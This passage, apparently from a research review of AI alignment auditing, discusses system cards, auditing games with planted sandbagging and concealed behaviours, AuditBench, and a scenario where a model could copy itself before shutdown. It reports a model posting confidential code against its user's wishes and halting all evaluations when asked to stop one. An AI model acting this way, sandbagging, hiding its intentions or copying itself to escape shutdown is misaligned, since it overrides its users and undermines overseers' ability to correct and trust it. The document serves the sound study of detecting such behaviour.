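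Developers also publish conclusions about whole models in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, includes a comprehensive alignment assessment. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. These conclusions come close to clearing a model, the task that auditing games have tested least. Treutlein and colleagues' game gives them some support, since it suggests that such an audit would detect a model that openly sabotaged its developer, but it did not test a model that hid its intentions or recognised the audit.

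The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, shows how much interpretation a verdict can require. According to *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of the card, the model had posted confidential code publicly against its user's wishes. When someone asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone's evaluations. Internal features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. The auditors had noticed and described the conduct, but active concealment features fit both explanations, so they do not by themselves rule out a hidden goal.

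*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model does not write down, and the assessment may underestimate how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Many of the AI evaluators also belong to the same model family, so their agreement may come from shared assumptions. These objections concern the miss rate, and more audits by the same methods would not resolve them. The critique does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

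A model can also get a clean score because it did not notice a reason to misbehave. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated audits across 16 scenarios. Each scenario gives the model a task and an opportunity to weaken a control over itself, which the task does not require. The audit measures how often the model clearly takes the opportunity. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several of the comparison models scored zero, but the transcripts showed that they never considered copying themselves because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A more capable model with the same disposition might notice and act differently.

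### Whether planted dispositions are a fair test

The main objection to auditing games is that planted dispositions may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. There is good evidence for this. The successful teams in Anthropic's game found documents that described the whole problem. Comparisons with base models also showed that the narrow fine-tuning used on *AuditBench*'s models leaves unusually clear traces.

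Planted dispositions can also be harder to find than those that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that their opponents trained sandbagging directly into the models, which therefore did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might plan it in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. Researchers also often train models to conceal a planted behaviour, while a model with an accidental flaw may have had no such training. If an accidental flaw appears in many ordinary answers, users may notice it before any auditor does.

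One reply is that auditors need a known answer to measure what they miss, so it is best to vary how researchers plant behaviours. *AuditBench* uses four planting methods, but its results show the limits of this approach. The best tool on one group of models gave little or no help on another, and white-box tools ranged from useful to harmful. A tool's average result over the four methods is therefore a poor prediction of how it will perform on a disposition that arose in another way.

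An agent that Anthropic built to hold probing conversations with models found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. When applied to Claude Opus 4, it also found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Its hit rate for unplanted behaviours is unknown because no one has a complete list of them.

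The first version of *AuditBench* had an accidental flaw. Many models given the stronger concealment training sometimes kept writing after their answer and invented the user's reply. The researchers found the flaw by scanning 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, and it appeared in 20% of them. They traced it to an error in about 11% of the training pairs for that concealment method, then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

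The scan flagged other unplanned behaviours, but none recurred reliably in about 17,000 further samples. They may have been rare accidents or mistakes by the language model that did the scanning. The one accidental flaw that the researchers confirmed was frequent and easy to recognise, so finding it is little evidence that the scan can detect rare or subtle ones.

Developers could get better evidence from behaviours that users discover after release. For each one, the developer could check whether the audit before release had found it, had recorded it in a transcript that nobody followed up, or had missed it. These behaviours would come from ordinary training, so the developer could calculate a miss rate without planting any. The rate would still leave out dispositions that neither auditors nor users found.
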